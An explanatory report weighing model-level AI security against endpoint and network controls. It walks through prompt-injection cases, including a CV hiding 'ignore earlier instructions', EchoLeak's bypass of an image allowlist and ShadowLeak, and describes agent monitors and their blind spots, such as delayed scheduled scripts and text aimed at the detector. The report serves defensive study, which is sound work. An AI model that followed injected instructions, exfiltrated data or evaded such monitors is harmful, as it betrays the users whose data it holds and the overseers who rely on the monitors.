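# Securing AI Models Directly versus Relying on Endpoint and Network Security

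## The dispute over where the controls belong

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who want to steal them, extract the data inside them or turn them against the organisations that run them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts that early researchers studied how to fool classifiers and how to defend them against corrupted training data, at a time when machine learning models were small components that did one bounded job, such as recognising images or flagging fraud. The field now also includes guarding the model as a valuable asset and containing AI systems that act on their own.

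Any organisation that runs an AI system already has security measures for its other computers. Practitioners disagree about how much of the new risk those measures cover, and therefore about what to work on next. Network-centric security protects an AI system mainly through the machines, accounts and connections around the model. Model-centric security protects the model itself by hardening its behaviour, screening its inputs and outputs, or verifying the training data and files behind it. Hardly anyone argues for using only one approach.

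### A typical deployment

An office assistant can run on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. When an employee types a question into the application, the application combines it with the developer's instructions and some documents from the company's data store. It sends the combined text (the prompt) to the model and returns the model's answer to the employee. *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sketches two versions of this set-up. In one, the company hosts the model on its own premises, and in the other, a third party hosts it. In both, the documents may come from the company's files, the web, or both. These choices matter for security because web pages contain text written by strangers, and the company's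 staff cannot patch or monitor a hosting provider's machines.

Developers can also connect the model to tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment system. An agent is a model with tools that let it read data and take actions over several steps. According to Gartner's *AI Cybersecurity Leadership* (2026), 53% of organisations have deployed agents they built themselves.

Conventional controls are the security measures that predate AI systems:

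- Identity and access management settles who may log in, and what each person or program may open once inside.
- Patching replaces software that has a known flaw with a corrected version.
- Endpoint monitoring records what programs do on laptops and servers, and can cut a suspicious machine off from the rest.
- Firewalls allow or refuse connections between networks according to fixed rules.
- Segmentation divides a network into compartments, so that an intruder on one machine cannot reach all the others.
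- Data-loss prevention searches outgoing traffic for confidential material and flags or blocks it.
- Logging keeps a record of events for later investigation.

All of these apply to the assistant's application, servers and data store, as they do to a payroll system. They also apply to the people who build models. Fidelis Security's *How Fidelis XDR Supports AI Risk Management* gives the example of a data scientist's workstation, which may hold a model's files and the credentials for the training pipeline, and have access to the training data. An intruder who takes over that machine by ordinary means doesn't need a sophisticated attack on the model.

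### Two meanings of "securing the model"

A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so in one sense, securing a model means protecting the weights and the files that contain them. A thief may copy the weights, a saboteur may replace them with altered ones, and a model file from a public repository may contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it.

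The other sense concerns what the model does when all files are intact and all machines are running properly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview. If this works, the candidate has manipulated the outcome without breaking into any system.

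That attack is a prompt injection. The table lists it with the other main attacks on AI systems and shows whether the attacker has to get past any conventional control in each case.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Does it take a break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Copies the model's files | Yes, or a dishonest insider |
| Prompt injection | Places instructions in content the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user or operator | No, if the model reads outside content such as email or web pages |
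| Jailbreak | As a user, writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse | No, a user's ordinary access is enough |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants | Not if the developer gathers data from public sources |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Not if the victim downloads the altered model |
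| Model extraction | Copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries (distillation, when the answers serve to train another model) | No, permission to ask questions is enough |
| Model inversion | Infers or reconstructs training data from the model's outputs | No, for the same reason |

Writers on the subject often switch between the two senses. Palo Alto Networks' *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?* warns of a problem with files, namely downloaded models that impersonated trusted brands and tried to steal credentials or run malicious code. It then tells security teams to "assess the model itself", and its list of things to assess includes both supply-chain manipulation and susceptibility to prompt injection, which is a problem with behaviour. Scanning every downloaded file does nothing about the hidden line in the CV, and training a model to disregard such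 lines does not protect its weights from theft. Backdoors involve both senses, since they can arrive in a file but show only in the model's behaviour.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, assumes that networks are already protected against unauthorised access and leaves out the theft of models through ordinary security holes. This is a sensible scope for a survey, but a reader who took its list of attacks as the whole risk would conclude that conventional controls do very little, because the guide excludes the cases where they are most useful.

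A model-level control is a single model-centric measure, such as training a model to resist malicious instructions, running a classifier that flags suspect incoming text, or testing a model for backdoors.

### Rules outside the model

Some of the most useful protections are system-level controls, which are neither model security nor endpoint and network security. A system-level control is a rule, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, that limits what the model's outputs can cause, whatever those outputs are. Suppose the office assistant reads email from strangers and can also make payments. The developer could train the model to resist instructions in email, or could add a system-level control by writing a few lines of code that disconnect the payment tool whenever a stranger's email is in the prompt.

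David C recommends protections of this kind over attempts to keep malicious content away from the model, and repeats a simple version of the idea from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not have access to the payment system, because nobody would give the stranger that access.

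A defender of the network-centric approach might claim, with some justification, that this privilege rule is plain access management. But most companies attach permissions to an account, and the assistant keeps the same account whether it is reading a director's memo or a stranger's email. Under the privilege rule, permissions have to depend on where the text came from. The rule does not belong to the model-centric approach either, because it leaves the model unchanged and works even if the injection succeeds. SC Media's *Where control exists in AI systems* lists five points at which an organisation can impose limits, and two of them suit such rules well: authority over which tools the system may use and how far its actions may reach, and checks on outputs before they trigger anything downstream.

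### The case for extending existing practice

The argument for relying mainly on conventional controls runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system is software, and it runs on ordinary machines under ordinary accounts.
2. An attacker who can reach the goal through an unpatched server has no reason to attack the model.
3. A separate security programme for AI costs money and attention, and it divides responsibility.
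4. So organisations should extend the controls they have to cover AI, and add new ones only where the old ones demonstrably fall short.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the best-known statement of this view in August 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring write that "AI is a type of software system" and that its developers should start with the practices the security community already expects of any software. They ask for memory-safe programming languages, public identifiers for vulnerabilities, inventories of components that include models and data, and protection against hostile code in model files. To support the premise about attackers, they give the example of carefully altered images, which researchers have shown can make a vision model misclassify what is in front of it. This might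 hide an object from a security camera. The attacker wants to change the model's output, which someone could also do by breaking into the underlying computer.

Lai and Spring accept that some assurance problems specific to AI remain after the standard engineering, but say that these matter primarily when the rest of the system is secure. This is a claim about what to secure first, so it gives an organisation less guidance as its other defences improve. A bank that patches promptly and segments its network has met the condition but still has to decide how to secure its AI assistant.

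Outsiders may be able to reconstruct training data from a model's answers, so a cautious policy would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data. This extension of existing practice is workable for an internal tool. But a company whose chatbot serves the public would have to train it only on data it was willing to publish, or accept the risk of a leak.

The fullest argument against separating AI security from other digital security appeared in *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) takes up a position that Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci had put to NIST, that policymakers should not treat AI separately and should regard its risks as extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise". That phrase places the burden of proof on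 whoever wants a new control. Dempsey also cautions that if security policies never mention AI, many people may not realise that the policies cover it. He and Grotto therefore recommend that organisations assume existing policies include AI and, for now, amend them to say so.

Two years later, *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (Dempsey, 2023) reported on a 2022 expert workshop whose discussion bears on the premise about attackers. Some participants observed that digital systems have so many other vulnerabilities that AI was not yet attackers' preferred route, but all of them expected attacks on models to become more frequent as organisations built models into more of their work. The premise was therefore an observation about 2022, and its strength depends on what attackers do now. The report kept the assumption that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity, but it made a large concession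 to the other side. It warned organisations against giving the job to existing security teams without further training, because assessing a model takes different expertise, and it suggested that flaws in models may resemble algorithmic bias more than ordinary software bugs.

The most recent prominent version of this argument comes from the research firm Gartner. Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025), in *CISO Edge*, hold that most AI cybersecurity risks do not need new controls, and that heads of security should expand their existing governance to keep AI-specific procedures to a minimum. They think a dedicated AI programme helps to set up the foundations but gets in the way afterwards. Gartner describes its publications as opinion, not fact, and the claim about "most" risks is best read that way. Even if it is correct, the remaining risks can account for a large part of the losses. Gartner's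 advice on agents is less sweeping. Its *Cybersecurity and AI* says that custom-built agents introduce new attack surfaces and are harder to predict because a probabilistic model generates their actions.

### The case for a distinct attack surface

The opposing argument starts from how models work.

1. A model's behaviour is learned from data, and nobody wrote it down as rules.
2. Instructions and data reach a language model through a single channel.
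3. Developers often cannot patch a flaw in a model as they would patch a bug.
4. So an attack can succeed while every conventional control works as intended, and something else has to deal with it.

The tendency of the recruiter's model to act on hidden text comes from its weights taken together, so its developers cannot look for a faulty line and correct it, as a programmer could if a payroll system paid some people twice. They can discourage the tendency with further training, but they cannot be sure that they have removed it. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, that flaws in AI systems tend to be more opaque and harder to verify and diagnose than flaws in other computer systems. They add that some flaws are inherent to the model or its training data, which makes them difficult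 to mitigate.

The single-channel claim is the most technical of the premises and probably the strongest. David C explains it by comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In a careless design, the program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form directly into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one, whether the earlier ones came from the developer or from a candidate's CV. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

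The Japanese trade publication @IT's *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」* notes that an AI system under attack may run to specification while somebody else controls its output. It returns no error, so ordinary fault monitoring has little to detect. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes AI as exposed to threats that traditional defences were not designed to handle, but its proposal extends an established practice. It proposes a shared knowledge base of indicators of compromise, the traces by which security teams recognise a known attack, with entries for AI models and their supply chains.

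Advocates of model-centric security sometimes infer too much from these premises. The failure of conventional controls to stop the hidden line in the CV does not show that a control on the model can stop it. The model is hard to fix for the same reasons that a firewall cannot block the attack. David C describes detectors, and training a model to put its instructions first, as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks such measures can lower the odds of a successful attack, but tells readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is too great, he advises, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

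The argument applies fully to prompt injection and jailbreaks, but it has little bearing on the theft of weights, where the model is simply a valuable file.

Official guidance contains both arguments, often side by side. Pillitteri and Vassilev say that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any software, while their colleagues' draft stresses how differently AI flaws behave. In spring 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) strongly recommends that organisations align the risks of agents with what they already have in place. The NSA's announcement of the same document (2026) refers to the "unique risks" of agents. These positions are compatible, because an existing security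 team can and should handle some risks that are new in kind. The two camps disagree about how much of the likely loss passes through the model's behaviour, and how much of that loss a control on the model would prevent.

### Who sells which layer

Much of the public writing on this question comes from companies with a product to sell. Proofpoint's *Why AI Security Is Not an Endpoint, Network, or Firewall Problem* says that CrowdStrike tells customers to secure AI at the endpoint, Zscaler at the network and Palo Alto Networks at the firewall, and that each is describing the architecture it already sells. The observation is shrewd, but Proofpoint is also a security vendor, and it makes the point in a buyer's guide that criticizes these three competitors.

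Fidelis Security, which sells network and endpoint monitoring and decoys to catch intruders, calls AI risk "a security operations problem, not an AI-native one". It acknowledges that none of its products touches a model's weights or reasoning. But it supports its position by claiming, without a source, that roughly 70% of the mitigations in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, correspond to controls that organisations already run. The article from Palo Alto Networks, which takes the other side, has a similar weakness. It reports that one financial institution had over 90,000 more models than it thought, but doesn't name the institution or explain what counted as a model.

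Commercial interest does not make any of these claims false. A company that sells endpoint monitoring probably knows a lot about attacks on endpoints. But it is poorly placed to notice attacks that never touch an endpoint, and it has no incentive to measure how much its product adds for a customer who already owns the other products.

### A test both sides could accept

NIST's work on AI controls suggests a way to make that measurement. Pillitteri and Vassilev assume an organisation that already has a security programme and working controls. The organisation assesses the risks of a particular use of AI, lists the controls that might manage each risk, and compares the list with what it already runs. They illustrate the method with the poisoning of a model, and nearly all the candidate controls are familiar ones: giving each account only the access it needs, controlling changes, monitoring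 systems, checking the integrity of software, vetting suppliers. The comparison then shows which AI-specific risks the existing controls address and which they do not. (NIST has since changed the project's name, and readers will now find it as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.)

By the same reasoning, any model-level control can be judged by its added protection, meaning how much it reduces expected loss when competent conventional controls are already in place. Those controls need to be competent for the comparison to be fair, because almost any new product looks valuable on a neglected network, where patching would have provided part of the same benefit.

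Laboratory tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. Suppose an input filter lowers that rate from 40% to 10%. The filter prevents very little harm if the assistant can only summarise public documents, but it may prevent a great deal if the assistant can move money. That benefit depends on the 10% rate holding against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack in response. A rule outside the model that stops the assistant from paying strangers might already have removed most of the loss, so any estimate of the filter's value has to account for system-level controls.

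## What endpoint and network controls see when a model is attacked

Suppose an employee asks the office AI assistant to summarise a supplier's proposal. The file contains a paragraph in white text on a white page that tells the assistant to open the company's client list and send the contents to an outside web address, and the model does so. The assistant works under the employee's account and has two tools, one for opening files and one for fetching web pages. The company runs the model on its own servers, so every step takes place on machines it monitors, which gives conventional controls their best chance of detecting the attack.

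| Step | Firewall | Identity system | Endpoint monitoring | Data-loss filter | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks for a summary | Encrypted connection to an approved server | Valid login | Browser in normal use | Short question, nothing confidential | User, time, application |
| Assistant opens the proposal | Traffic between approved servers | Account may open the file | Ordinary file read, no malicious code | A supplier's text, nothing to protect | File opened |
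| Application sends the prompt to the model | Traffic between approved servers | Valid key | Application in normal use | Nothing leaving the company | Request to the model |
| Model asks for the client list, and the tool opens it | Traffic between approved servers | Account may open the list | Ordinary file read | Nothing leaving the company | Second file opened |
| Tool sends the list out | Connection to an outside address, perhaps a new one | No new login | Web request from a program that often makes them | Client records, if the filter can read the traffic | Outgoing request |

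Nothing looks abnormal in the first three rows. In the fourth, an analyst who compared the employee's question with the record of opened files might ask why summarising a supplier's proposal required the client list. But assistants routinely open several files to answer one question. The request in the last row is the first event with a real chance of raising an alarm. A firewall that allows only approved destinations would block it, and a data-loss filter might recognise the client records.

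### Stopping the data on its way out

A real attack of this kind nearly failed at that last step. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack. The attacker sent an email with no attachment or malicious code, worded as a normal request to its human recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the hidden instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's program would automatically try to load the image, which would send the details to the owner of that address.

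At first this did not work, because a browser rule blocked images from any domain outside an approved list. Such rules are a standard web defence and are not specific to AI. The researchers got round it by finding an approved Microsoft Teams address that would fetch outside pages. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. A list of approved destinations is worth having, but attackers can bypass it if any service on the list will fetch outside pages for them.

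A company can't apply its own list at all when the data leave from somebody else's machines. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail. One email with hidden instructions made the agent pass personal details from the inbox to the attacker's server, and after several failed designs the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's cloud made the outgoing request. Radware therefore says that a company's web gateway, endpoint monitoring and browser policies could neither see nor intercept the leak. Radware sells security products, including one for agents, but here the architecture supports it, since the employee's laptop never made the connection. (OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025.)

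### What an investigator finds afterwards

Logs of AI assistants record more than the table suggests, though they have an important gap. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Copilot audit log records the user, the time, the application, every file or message that Copilot accessed, and the sensitivity label on each. Someone investigating the supplier's proposal could therefore confirm that the assistant opened the client list during that conversation.

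The audit log for Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, contains an identifier for the conversation thread but not its text, according to Microsoft's logging guide. TechInformed reports that under Microsoft's incident-response playbook, investigators use separate compliance tools to find prompts and responses. There are good privacy reasons for keeping the text out of the log, but an analyst who watches only the log will see which files the assistant opened and not what prompted it to open them.

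The same log has one field that marks a resource in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection, and another that marks jailbreak attempts. Both flags come from screening the text, so they are the output of a model-level control stored in a conventional record, and they miss any attack the screening misses. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, so the injection flag presumably would not have been set.

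### Why the traffic passes

Each control in the table checks something that the attack does not change, such as a server's address, a login's validity or a program's usual behaviour. A valid account that sends well-formed text over an encrypted connection passes all of these checks. Decrypting the traffic would not help much, because the malicious paragraph is ordinary English. It does harm only because the model treated a supplier's text as an instruction from the employee.

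Many companies make this worse by giving the assistant its own account, with wider access than any user has. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a model that compares financial records and can read several users' data at once. A user who can see only one record through the normal interface might get the model to fetch the others. The identity system would record a permitted account reading permitted data. The article concludes that designers should treat the model as a potential attacker.

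Conventional controls do much better when the attacker has to do something they can detect without interpreting language. If a thief steals the key an application uses to log in to a hosted model, the identity system may record the key being used from an unfamiliar network or at many times the normal volume. A company that scans its own addresses will find a model server left open to the internet. If malware on the server contacts a machine that nobody in the company has contacted before, the firewall can block that destination. These controls can still fail, as a careful thief can keep the volume low.

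Some advocates of new tools ignore this. A VentureBeat article lists eleven attacks that it says "bypass every traditional security control". Prompt injection belongs on that list, but the list also includes employees pasting confidential material into public chatbots. The article recommends removing personal information before the text leaves, which is data-loss prevention. Two more entries, deepfake calls and synthetic identities, are frauds against people and identity checks, not attacks on a company's model. The article's first recommendation is to automate patching, which is also a traditional control.

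### What endpoint data can show

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, measures what endpoint data reveals about agents. It covers 4,047 agent sessions, some harmless and some under attack, with two kinds of evidence for each. The first is the application's view, which consists of the prompt, the list of available tools and the transcript. The second is the trace of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's core (the kernel) to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. The study scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

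The default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor for Linux servers, scored about 0.57, barely better than guessing. An ordinary statistical classifier reached 0.75 and a small language model trained for the task reached 0.92, though both were given only system calls and were tested on families of attack absent from their training. So a good part of the weakness of endpoint monitoring lies in rules written for servers, rather than in a lack of data, and better rules could correct some of it.

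How much they could recover depends on the attack. In one type, a tampered tool reads a password file and writes the contents to a log. None of this appears in the transcript, and detectors that used the application's view averaged 0.59, against 0.98 for those that used system calls. In another type, hostile text in a retrieved document changes only what the agent writes. There, detectors that used system calls scored 0.70, against 0.91 for those that used the application's view. If the supplier's hidden paragraph had only told the assistant to praise the proposal, endpoint monitoring would have had almost nothing to record. For nearly every attack type, detectors that used both kinds of evidence did best.

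These scores probably overstate the detectors' performance. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the evidence showed that the attack took effect. When they also counted sessions in which the hostile material was present but had no observed effect, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18. Their method also requires each agent to run in its own container, an isolated compartment on a server, and does not cover agents inside desktop programs.

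### From a written policy to an enforceable rule

A company's policy might be "do not disclose client data". To enforce it, somebody has to restate it in terms a tool can check, such as files, programs and addresses. These terms leave out much of what the policy means. A rule can forbid the assistant to open the client list, but then the assistant can't help the sales team. A filter can search for account numbers, but it will miss a sentence like "their largest customer is about to leave", which discloses client data without containing one. It may also block an email that sends a client their own records, which is not a breach.

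Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured the problem for coding agents, whose developers write instructions for them in plain-language files. They collected these files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. They sorted the policies by the least demanding check that could enforce each one:

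- 29% need only a single event, such as one command or one network connection ("never push to main directly").
- 38% require inspection of what a file contains.
- 16% depend on several events, as in "run the full test suite before committing".
- 17% concern reasoning, communication or style, and leave nothing in the system to check.

A defender of conventional controls could point out that 83% of these policies leave some trace in the system. But firewalls and simple endpoint rules work on single events, which covers the 29%. Most policies are also too vague to enforce as written. Of the 1,127 that leave a trace, only 26% name all the commands and files concerned. Another 64% depend on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests, and the rest depend on the task in hand, for example on whether somebody has given approval. Policies about client confidentiality are probably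 harder still, since a coding agent's rules mostly concern commands and files in the first place. (Zheng and colleagues propose that agents turn policies into precise rules which the operating system then enforces, a system-level control.)

Even a single event can require context to interpret. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds an entry to a server's list of scheduled tasks. This is routine maintenance if an administrator asked for it, but it gives an intruder a foothold if the instruction came from a web page. The system calls are identical, so no rule about the task file can distinguish the two cases without also looking at the request.

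### Gateways that read prompts

Vendors have responded by moving familiar tools to places where they can read the text. An AI gateway is a server through which a company routes traffic between its applications and the models or tools they use. It works much like a web proxy, which forwards employees' web traffic and can block some of it. Because the gateway handles prompts and answers unencrypted, it can record them in full, limit how much each user sends, remove confidential details and refuse requests to models the company hasn't approved.

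All of these are conventional security controls applied at the gateway, and most are useful. Recognising hostile instructions is harder because it depends on what the text means. The methods in the VentureBeat article include classifying text for malicious intent, decoding disguised text before inspection, and tracking whole conversations to catch requests spread across several harmless-looking messages. The EchoLeak email got past a classifier that Microsoft already had in front of Copilot.

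A gateway also can inspect only what passes through it. It may record that an agent asked a tool to run a script, but not what the script did on the machine. In the Deep Research case, the provider's agent fetched the mail and made the web request within the provider's cloud, so the customer had nowhere to put a gateway. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, adds that gateways require changes to the programs that run agents, do not work with answers that arrive piece by piece, and do not capture the context of a tool call, such as the prompt that led to it. The study was explaining why its team had built something else, so a gateway vendor might dispute the details.

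### Monitoring agents on the endpoint

The alternative is to collect the agent's text and actions on the machine where it runs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It copies the agent's messages to the model just before they are encrypted and the model's replies just after they are decrypted, and records system calls at the same time. It then links messages to actions using three clues: which program started which, whether an action followed a model's answer within half a second, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. A second language model uses the combined record to judge whether the actions fit the task.

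In one test, a developer's agent was building software when the project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal. The monitoring slowed the agent by about 3% on average.

It is weak against delayed actions. If the hijacked agent schedules a script to run an hour later, the operating system starts the script, so no chain of parent processes leads back to the agent, and the half-second window has passed. AgentLoupe, the system from Bao and colleagues, labels every file and connection the agent touches with the exchange with the model that led to the action. The label stays on the file until something else opens it. The labels traced the damage back to its origin in two staged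 attacks, but reduced speed by up to 8%. Two attacks are only a demonstration, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the labels mislead.

### The ADR study

Li and colleagues tested the idea at a much larger scale. When they reported on their system, Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), it had run at Uber for over ten months, had reached more than 7,200 machines and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A small program on each MacBook reads the records that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code store locally, and reconstructs each session, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. A cheap language model screens the sessions. A stronger model investigates any that look suspicious, and can draw on the tools' source code, a catalogue of known attack techniques and the company's policies.

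ADR-Bench, a benchmark built to evaluate the ADR detector, contains 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. The 302 tasks draw on 133 tool servers and average 28.5 tool calls each, and the attacks cover 17 techniques. ADR found 28 of the 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. Three existing detectors each found 8 to 17 attacks and wrongly flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, ADR found all 38 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks.

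The comparison on ADR-Bench somewhat favours ADR, because Li and colleagues built both the benchmark and the detector around the same 17 techniques, and the detector can look those techniques up. The benchmark is also an easy test of the gap between policies and rules, since removing the detector's access to company policies made almost no difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to attacks that broke obvious security principles. ADR did worst on abuse of permissions, where it found one attack in five. The identity system also helps least there, because the account often has the access that the attacker wants.

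Zero false alarms out of 260 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which at 10,000 sessions a day would mean about a hundred false alarms daily. In live use, Uber's analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false positives, 17% to be real but harmless (mostly the company's own security testers), and 34% to be real problems. Li and colleagues note that many of the false positives were cautious referrals of complicated sessions. The 67% and the zero are benchmark results, and nobody knows what share of real attacks ADR catches at Uber.

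The most frequent real problem was employees' sessions sending passwords and keys outside the company. ADR found hundreds of these cases, but it collects records only once an hour, so the credentials had often already left by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a filter that checks each prompt before the agent sends it. The filter doesn't use a language model, but searches for text that is formatted like a key or looks too random to be prose. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. According to Li and colleagues, such simple checks work well for fixed patterns but fail when detecting an attack requires understanding what a tool does or what the company allows.

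### Which of these tools are still network-centric

Where a tool runs doesn't reliably indicate its type. Uber's credential filter runs inside the agent's working loop, but it is data-loss prevention, and a company that already owns a data-loss prevention product could use it to do much the same. Falco's rules and a gateway's quotas, access lists and records are also network-centric. AgentLoupe's labels extend ordinary endpoint monitoring.

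A gateway's injection classifier is a model-level control, even when it is sold as an upgrade to a network product, because it screens the model's inputs. The language models in AgentSight and ADR are also model-level controls, since they check prompts and outputs for signs that an agent is misbehaving. Like the agents they monitor, these models can be influenced by text. Li and colleagues list the risk that an attacker may write text to influence the detector, which isn't possible with a firewall rule. The distinction between model-level and endpoint controls matters when a company assesses its existing protection. Most endpoint monitoring in use today collects system events without the prompts behind them, so a company that has it should not expect ADR's results.

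## Which risks taxonomies and control catalogues treat as specific to models

The compilers of the main published lists of AI attacks had different purposes and counted different things as "AI risk." If a security team marked the attacks its existing controls cover and treated the rest as the case for model-level controls, the result would depend heavily on which list it used.

### How the attack taxonomies are built

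MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that many security teams already use. MITRE compiles it from reports of real intrusions and sorts the behaviour into tactics and techniques. Tactics are an attacker's goals at a given stage, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. Techniques are ways to achieve those goals, such as phishing or logging in with a stolen password.

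ATLAS, the catalogue behind Fidelis Security's 70% claim, is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems. It has the same layout as ATT&CK and shares some techniques with it, since someone who attacks an AI system may also phish an employee. It also has tactics with no equivalent in ATT&CK. One is gaining access to a model, which may require only an account with a public service. Another is preparing an attack on the model, for example by training a copy to practise on. The two catalogues also differ in their standard of evidence. ATLAS includes demonstrations by researchers and red teams (people who attack a system to test it) as well as real incidents, so a technique can appear there before any criminal has used it.

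This casts some doubt on the 70% figure, even if Fidelis counted correctly. A catalogue that follows an attack from the first phishing email to the final theft will contain many familiar steps that match familiar controls. The share would fall if MITRE listed only the steps that involve the model.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025 edition), covers attacks on machine learning and mostly leaves out ordinary break-ins. It separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. For predictive systems, the main classes are evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning, and attacks on the privacy of the training data. For generative systems, it adds misuse, which includes jailbreaks, and prompt injection through outside content. It describes each attack by the stage of the model's life at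 which it happens and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

Conventional security is prominent in ATLAS but marginal in NIST's taxonomy because the two documents differ in scope. This difference doesn't show which controls matter more.

### The OWASP ranking

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its ranking of weaknesses in web applications. Its Top 10 for large language model (LLM) Applications is written from the perspective of a developer who builds a model into a product. An entry may be a route of attack, a design mistake or a kind of harm. The third edition came out in August 2026, and the table follows the order reported in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* and other accounts.

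| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that escapes through answers, tool calls, logs or other channels |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Tampered or unsafe models, datasets and software from third parties |
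| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data or model files that build harmful behaviour into the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Use that exhausts a service, runs up its bill or clones its model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output that a person or a program acts on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users are not meant to see |
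| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that finds documents for the model by similarity of meaning |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Model output that other software uses without checking it |

OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than the rest of this report does. Its definition includes input from the user, so it covers jailbreaks.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, a change supported by both the experts' vote and the incident data, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes. The first is excessive functionality, as when a tool for reading documents can also delete them. The second is excessive permission, as when a feature that only needs to read a database connects through an account that can change it. The third is excessive autonomy, as when an agent takes an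 irreversible step without anyone's approval.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told the security vendor ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own flaws, so restricting it makes the organisation less secure. That may be a fair warning against restricting agents indiscriminately, but OWASP's entry concerns access beyond what the task requires. An agent assigned to repair code would need permission to change it.

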